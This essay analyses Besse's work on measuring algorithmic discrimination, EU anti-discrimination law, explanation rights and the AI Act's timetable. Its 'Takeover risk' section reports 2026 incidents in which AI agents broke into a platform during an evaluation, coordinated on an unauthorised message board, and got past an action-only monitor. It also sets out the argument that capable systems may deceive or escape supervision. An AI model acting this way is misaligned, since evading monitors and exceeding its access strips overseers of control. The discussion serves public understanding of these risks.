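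The switching test mainly detects direct use of the variable. If the lender above never looks at sex, switching it changes nothing. In 2021 Besse tried the test on a logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no outcomes, and got a ratio of 0.90, whereas the actual DI between women and men was 0.25. He concluded that testing detected no discrimination. By the stricter standard of 2018, though, a ratio other than 1 suggests that switching changed some decisions, and the people who received those decisions would have a complaint.

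### The Adult income study

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) tried these remedies in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning through the prism of Statistical Parity*, published in The American Statistician in 2021. They used Adult, a standard data set that lists the age, education, occupation, working hours and other details of about 48,000 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for a credit decision.

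In the recorded incomes, the DI was 0.36 for women relative to men (interval 0.34 to 0.38) and 0.60 for non-white relative to white people (interval 0.57 to 0.64). To check the formula, the authors redrew the data 1,000 times and got practically the same interval for sex. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022), which presents their interval, also mentions resampling as an alternative.

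They then trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, gradient boosting (which combines many small trees) and a neural network. All four gave women a lower DI than the recorded incomes did. Gradient boosting was the most accurate, and the authors used it, the regression and the tree to compare corrections for sex:

| Correction | DI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train on equal numbers of women and men | Similar | Similar |
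| Delete sex | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Decide as if female and as if male, keep the better result | Little change | Little change |
| Train a separate model for each sex | Somewhat higher | Fairly stable |
| Lower the cut-off for women | Close to 0.8 | A loss they call reasonable |

The third correction is a deliberate trick. It passes any switching test by construction and leaves the group disparity almost intact.

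Besse's 2021 article gives exact figures for a similar experiment, with 36,000 people for training and 9,000 for testing. Disparate impact (DI) was 0.38 in the data, 0.25 for logistic regression, 0.27 for logistic regression without sex as a variable, and 0.36 for a random forest. The random forest was more accurate (0.86 against 0.84) and roughly reproduced the existing disparity, while logistic regression, which is simpler and easier to interpret, made it worse.

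The lower cut-off produces more false positives among women, which the average accuracy does not show. In the 2021 data, 31.5% of men and 11.6% of women had high incomes. If a lender approved 31.5% of men, a DI of 0.8 would require it to approve 25.2% of women, and at least 54% of those women would not have high incomes. The 2020 study reports a sharp rise in false positives among women and warns that this could seriously harm whoever relies on the decisions. One can still defend the correction as a policy for reducing inequality, but it is hard to defend as the removal of a technical error.

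Besse and colleagues conclude that deleting the sensitive variable and testing by switching its value are irrelevant to the fairness of learning algorithms. Their results support this for group disparities on one data set. Their argument is weaker where they present deletion as a GDPR recommendation and test it by removing sex, because the GDPR's special categories include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not sex.

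Besse later recommended considering DI, the error rate in each group and the kinds of error together. In the 2021 data, for example, the predictions were wrong less often for women (7.9%) than for men (17%), but the errors tended to favour men. Among people with low incomes, 8% of men and 2% of women wrongly received favourable decisions. Among those with high incomes, 41% of women and 38% of men were wrongly refused.

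### Indirect discrimination in European law

The 2018 paper says that French and European law recognise only individual cases of discrimination. This was already wrong in 2018, because a French law of 27 May 2008 implementing EU directives also forbids indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination is an apparently neutral rule or practice that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and uses necessary and appropriate means. The European Court of Justice had applied the idea to pay in *Bilka* (1986), a case about a department store that restricted part-timers' access to its pension scheme. The Court held that the restriction breached equal pay if it affected far more women than men and the store had no objective justification.

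The mistake probably came from reading the criminal code, which punishes intentional discrimination and which the paper quotes at length. Civil law requires no intent for indirect discrimination, and once a claimant establishes facts that suggest it, the defendant must justify the practice. In the same year, in a study for the Council of Europe titled *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et décisions algorithmiques*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) treated anti-discrimination law as one of the main legal tools against unfair algorithms but pointed out its gaps.

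Besse corrected himself in 2021. He quoted the 2008 law and complained more narrowly that it gives no way to establish when a group's disadvantage amounts to discrimination. In *Risques discriminatoires des algorithmes impliqués dans des systèmes d'IA* (2022), slides for a government conference, he called the law strict but inapplicable. In *European Compliance of AI Systems* (2022), he objected that the EU's draft AI Act did not specify how to measure discrimination either.

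EU law has no equivalent of the 0.8 threshold, but "inapplicable" goes too far, because courts do weigh statistics. The *Seymour-Smith* case concerned a British rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified, a ratio of 0.89, which would have ended the case at the first step under a four-fifths rule. The European Court said in 1999 that these figures did not on their face show a considerable gap, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted. The House of Lords found in 2000 that this gap did count, and then accepted the government's justification.

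Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that no single metric can take over the task of European judges, who decide case by case whom to compare, how large a gap matters and whether a justification holds. The choice of comparison alone can reverse a result. Suppose one job accepts 60% of all applicants and another 20%, whatever their sex. If 80% of men apply for the first job and 80% of women for the second, the overall DI is 0.54, although it is exactly 1 within each job. Wachter and her co-authors recommend a statistic that compares the groups within such categories, as evidence for a judge to interpret. Besse partly agrees, writing in 2021 that differences between applicants' files can distort DI and that one must look for other explanations.

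His preferred correction, a lower cut-off for women, also faces a legal obstacle because it treats people differently by sex, which EU law permits only within narrow limits as positive action. The Adult study concedes that the procedure "may be judged as unfair", and the 2022 slides note that such corrections have no legal framework.

The AI Act has not closed the gap between statistical and legal definitions of discrimination. In *It's complicated* (2025), Kristof Meding finds that its rules on input data for high-risk systems and on monitoring their outputs are partly inconsistent, and he recommends more specific methods for auditing and testing. Besse had already been asking for much the same. Such methods could specify which rates a company must report, for which groups and with what margin of error, while leaving courts to decide whether a disparity is justified.

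## Explanation, error and the AI Act

Measuring a disparity between groups doesn't explain why a bank refused a particular borrower a loan, or show how often its algorithm gets such cases wrong. In their 2018 paper, Besse and colleagues argued that European law gave little help with getting an explanation and none with finding out the error rate.

### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Besse and colleagues thought that these exceptions left the rule with little force. Credit and housing nearly always involve a contract, and people accept a website's terms by using it. Consent is easy to collect online, but few people understand the processing they are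 agreeing to.

The contract exception covers only automation that the contract makes necessary, and data protection authorities interpret necessity strictly. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still request human intervention and contest the decision. But the GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in its preamble. Its binding articles entitle people to useful information about the "logic involved", which Besse and colleagues took to mean a general description of the system.

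French law went further in 2018, though mainly for public bodies. An administration that decides by algorithm must tell the person so, or the decision is void. It must also be able to explain in detail how the algorithm handled the case. Under a 2017 decree, people can ask how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used, which parameters and weights it applied to their case, and which operations it performed. The Constitutional Council added that an administration may not rely solely on an algorithm if secrecy prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works, or if the algorithm rewrites its own rules without human control.

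The decree suits a points system. If an office gives three points for a low income and two for each child, a clerk can show the sum. A random forest of several hundred trees has no such weights. Besse and colleagues therefore call a decision *interpretable* if one can trace it from the person's characteristics to the result, and *explainable* if one can only identify the variables that mattered most. Even a weaker explanation can expose a fault. In one well-known experiment, such an explanation showed that an image classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf because the wolves in its training photographs all stood in snow.

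For an individual, they suggest finding the change that would have reversed the decision. Suppose a bank lends above a score of 0.50, an applicant gets 0.46, and each extra €1,000 of income adds about 0.02. The bank can then say that €2,000 more would probably have been enough. This assumes that the score changes linearly with income near the applicant's level, so the estimate may be wrong for someone much richer or poorer.

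The European Court of Justice has since strengthened the right. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula doesn't satisfy this duty, but showing how different data would have changed the result may. A company that invokes trade secrets must let an authority or court weigh them against the person's rights. The 2018 paper's pessimism about explanation is therefore out of date, although the exceptions remain.

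### Telling people the error rate

Besse and colleagues wanted a rule on algorithmic error modelled on the law that makes French pollsters publish their margins of uncertainty. They thought it too early to ask for other new legislation, since nobody yet knew how well the recent laws would work. They complained that technology companies publicise their successes in image recognition and games, while predictions of human behaviour are far less accurate. In the slides *Impacts & Risques des Algorithmes d'IA* (2020), Besse, Castets Renard and Loubes contrast a 3% error rate for images with the far higher rate for predicting reoffending.

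They wanted the law to impose a duty like a doctor's, to do the best that current knowledge allows and to disclose the risk, rather than to guarantee correct decisions.

The analogy with polls is imperfect, because a larger sample narrows a poll's margin of error but, as Besse had warned, cannot remove the error in predicting one person's behaviour. A single figure can also mislead. In Besse's credit example, the error rate for men was 17% overall and 38% among those with high incomes, yet only about 16% of the men refused had high incomes. The last figure is the most useful to a man who has been refused. The problem is worse with rare events. If a disaster strikes once in 1,000 cases, a system that never predicts it is right 99.9% of the time. Besse called such a system useless or even dangerous in March 2021. A disclosure law would have to specify which error rate to publish, and for whom.

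### From charters to enforceable law

The 2018 paper ended with fairly soft remedies, such as codes of conduct, a Hippocratic oath for data scientists and an independent label for companies that pass an audit. But in teaching slides for 2020–2021, *Risques Éthiques & Juridiques des Impacts Sociétaux des Algorithmes d'IA* (2020), Besse warned of "ethical washing" and preferred one applicable law to dozens of ethics charters.

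Besse argues that companies sign charters to win trust, because they need personal data and people who distrust them will stop supplying it. But the companies answer to their shareholders, and a promise that nobody can enforce gives the public little reason to believe them. Besse uses "applicable" to mean, among other things, that someone can detect a breach.

In 2022 Besse wrote that the repeated convictions of technology companies proved ethics charters useless. This is weak evidence because the convictions he mentions were notably for abuse of a dominant market position, which such charters hardly address, and because they also show that companies break enforceable laws.

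In the March 2021 paper, Besse argued that a data scientist in Europe could put almost any model into service, from a simple discriminatory one to one with an arbitrary amount of positive discrimination, and that no control procedure existed to challenge the choice. He concluded that a later audit is impossible without documentation made beforehand. The switching test can't replace that documentation, and outsiders who invent test cases can't know whether those cases resemble the system's real use.

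"Impossible" is too strong, since ProPublica audited COMPAS from public records without the vendor's help. But that audit needed the defendants' scores and records of what they did afterwards, and banks and employers seldom publish comparable data.

### What a statistician can check

The European Commission proposed such documentation in April 2021, in its draft of the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk of each use. Within two months, Besse (2021) reviewed the draft article by article in *Statistique & Règlement Européen des Systèmes d'IA (AI Act)*. He largely welcomed it because developers of high-risk systems could no longer just pursue the best score, as in a prediction contest, and would have to return to the slow examination of data that had always been the statistician's job.

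The draft AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, and allowed them to process sensitive information such as ethnic origin for that purpose, under safeguards. Besse later wrote that this permission avoided a form of hypocrisy, since an audit for disparate impact needs such data. The draft also required data to be complete and free of errors, which no large dataset is. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

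Besse's main advice on accuracy is that the test sample should resemble the data the system will handle in use, including its defects. A random part of the training file comes from the same equipment and has gone through the same cleaning, so testing on it overstates the system's accuracy. He blames this shortcut for many irreproducible results in academic research, and cites reviews of medical imaging. His own credit example also splits the Adult file at random, though he calls it a toy example.

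Robustness means that a few abnormal records should not distort the rule. One record that is off by 10 counts as much as 100 records that are off by 1 if training minimises squared errors, but only as much as 10 such records if it minimises absolute errors. Besse adds that a system in use should detect cases unlike anything in its training data and give no decision on them. Resilience concerns breakdowns. If a sensor fails, the system might estimate the missing value, continue in a reduced mode, or sound an alarm and stop.

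These requirements conflict. In the credit example, a decision tree with about a hundred leaves predicted better than logistic regression, but a tree cut to about ten leaves, so that a person could follow it, was no more accurate than the regression. Besse settled on the small tree with a lower cut-off for women, and accepted that the bank would make more bad loans. He called this the search for a least bad solution, which mixes technical choices with economic, legal and political ones. He wanted the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to write those choices down.

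That is why he valued the documentation so highly. It reverses the burden of proof, because the provider has to show that it did what was technically possible. The draft also required operating logs, which let the provider notice when performance drifts and retrain or withdraw the system.

### The person affected

Besse's sharpest criticism of the draft was that it gave information to the *utilisateur*, the organisation that uses a system, but nothing new to the *usager*, the person the system affects. A bank, for example, would receive the instructions, the accuracy figures and the warnings about bias, while its customer would still depend on the GDPR and on the professional ethics of the bank's staff. He also asked who, besides the bank, could see the documentation.

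The final Act, published in July 2024 in the Journal officiel de l'Union européenne (2024), partly addresses his concerns. An organisation that uses a listed high-risk system to make or support decisions about people must tell them. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Anyone can complain to a supervisory authority, and the public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation.

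But the bank receives the accuracy figures, and Article 86 doesn't oblige it to pass them on, so the 2018 demand for disclosure of error is half met.

In June 2021, Besse had also hoped that standards bodies would quickly settle how to measure bias. By December 2022, he thought the competent authorities were unlikely to take a position on this. The final Act adds a duty to prevent and mitigate bias but still prescribes no way to measure it.

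### Self-assessment and outside assessment

In *Intelligence artificielle*, published in La Croix on 14 May 2024, Besse, the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier and the journalist Juliette Duquesne attacked the Act more broadly. They wrote that it provides for no conformity check before the deployment of systems that affect people's access to health care, jobs, education, justice or credit.

Taken literally, this is wrong. Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market. But for hiring, credit, education and justice, the provider does this check itself. It compares its quality management and documentation with the requirements, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark. An outside body must assess biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. Outside assessment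 also applies to AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices, so health care is a poor example of the gap.

Besse knew the difference between the two routes, having described both in June 2021. In 2022 he called the procedure for systems that affect people merely declarative. In June 2023 he co-signed an op-ed in Le Point which said that the coming regulation provided for a conformity examination before a system reached the market. The La Croix sentence makes sense only if self-assessment doesn't count as a check.

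There is a good case for outside assessment of AI systems, because otherwise the company with the most to gain from a favourable result decides whether its own system passes. Besse found it odd that a lift with rudimentary logic would need an outside certificate while a score used in court would not. The EU's legislators replied in the AI Act's preamble that existing certifiers know product safety but the risks of AI are different, so outside assessment should be limited at first. Besse had also noted that an auditor would need very advanced skills to detect failings, deliberate or not.

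A false declaration is risky, since a provider that breaches its duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fines deter providers only if an authority has the staff to check their declarations.

### The name, the models and the environment

The op-ed in Le Point was about the term "artificial intelligence". In its example, two graduates with the same diploma apply for the same job. Khadija lives in Seine-Saint-Denis, a poor area near Paris, and lists oriental dance as a hobby. Nicolas lives in the wealthy seventh arrondissement and plays volleyball. The recruiters use sorting software, and only Nicolas gets an interview. Whether the AI Act protects Khadija could depend on whether that software counts as AI.

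The six signatories argued that the term came from marketing and makes people think of machines dominating humans, when the law should deal with specific programs and the people responsible for them. They preferred "algorithmic decision-support system", in line with an opinion of France's human rights commission. They noted that traffic law refers to land motor vehicles and so avoids debates about the flying cars of *Blade Runner*. In 2021, however, Besse had called the draft's definition pragmatic and very flexible.

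The legislators kept the term "AI system" and defined it as a system that can infer outputs from the data it receives. According to the preamble, this excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The Act therefore covers the system that screened Khadija's application if it was a model trained on past hires, but probably not if it only applied a list of postcodes that someone had typed in. French law forbids discrimination by place of residence in either case. The signatories had found a real problem, but their own term would fit text generators badly, because a text generator need not support any decision.

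By late 2023 such generators were central to the negotiations. Le Monde's *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) called for binding duties on the makers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. France, Germany and Italy were resisting such rules. The fourteen specialists who signed it included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the roboticist Raja Chatila, who had also signed the Le Point text. Besse keeps a copy on his website, but this does not show that he signed it.

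The AI Act largely adopts the position taken in the op-ed. Makers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for the companies that build on them, and makers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. But the Act does not require the independent pre-release tests called for in the op-ed.

One of these duties is to document a general-purpose model's known or estimated energy consumption, which contradicts another claim in La Croix, that the regulation takes no account of the environment. But Besnier and colleagues are right that this amounts to little. The figure goes to the authorities on request, not to the public, and makers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act sets no limit on consumption and doesn't require the weighing of benefits against environmental harm that Besse had wanted since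 2021. It also largely leaves out the manufacture of equipment, which the op-ed considers the largest source of digital pollution.

### Takeover risk

Besnier and colleagues also wrote that debates about machines taking control distract the public from more insidious dangers. They fear that people will become machine-like by dealing with machines all day, and that unreliable predictions will govern access to jobs and credit. Besse's 2020 slides had set aside the "singularity" and Asimov's laws as science fiction, but only to define their subject, whereas in 2024 he was judging which dangers deserve attention.

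Bengio and others who worry about loss of control argue that deception or escaping supervision may help a system succeed when it pursues a goal over many steps. This argument does not assume that machines are conscious or resemble humans. The more capable the system, the harder it is for people to notice and correct such behaviour. Some mistakes could be irreversible, and it would then be too late to develop safeguards.

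Events in 2026 have made this harder to dismiss. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part and had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

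Neither finding shows an attempt to seize power. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, and the institute had told its models to escape, so its test measured ability rather than inclination. But both findings concern real systems evading human control, which the La Croix article treated as a subject for films.

Besse describes AI as a rule that copies past decisions, which fits a credit score much better than these agents. His priorities are still defensible, because biased or mistaken scores harm people now and companies do profit from exaggerating what their products can do. The claim of distraction is weaker, because documentation, outside testing and checks before deployment would help against both dangers, and the La Croix article itself called for such checks.

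### The timetable in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties due to phase in over 6 to 36 months, as Dubost (2026), in *Calendrier de mise en œuvre du RIA*, explains. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on new dates in May 2026:

| Duties | Original date | Date agreed in May 2026 |
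|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

On this timetable the bans already apply, including the ban on most emotion recognition at work, which the La Croix piece welcomed. The duties on general-purpose models also apply, and the Commission has been able to fine the makers of these models since August 2026. The main requirements for high-risk systems, which cover data quality, documentation, logging, accuracy and conformity assessment, do not yet apply. The right to an explanation under Article 86 presumably does not yet apply either, since it depends on a system being classified as high-risk.

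One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Besse had warned in June 2021 that the lack of standards for measuring bias would make the Act harder to apply. The latest of his texts on the Act discussed here, an op-ed in La Croix, appeared two years before the postponement. Until December 2027, a company can put Khadija's recruitment software on the market without a conformity assessment, though the GDPR and the French law on indirect discrimination already apply to its use.
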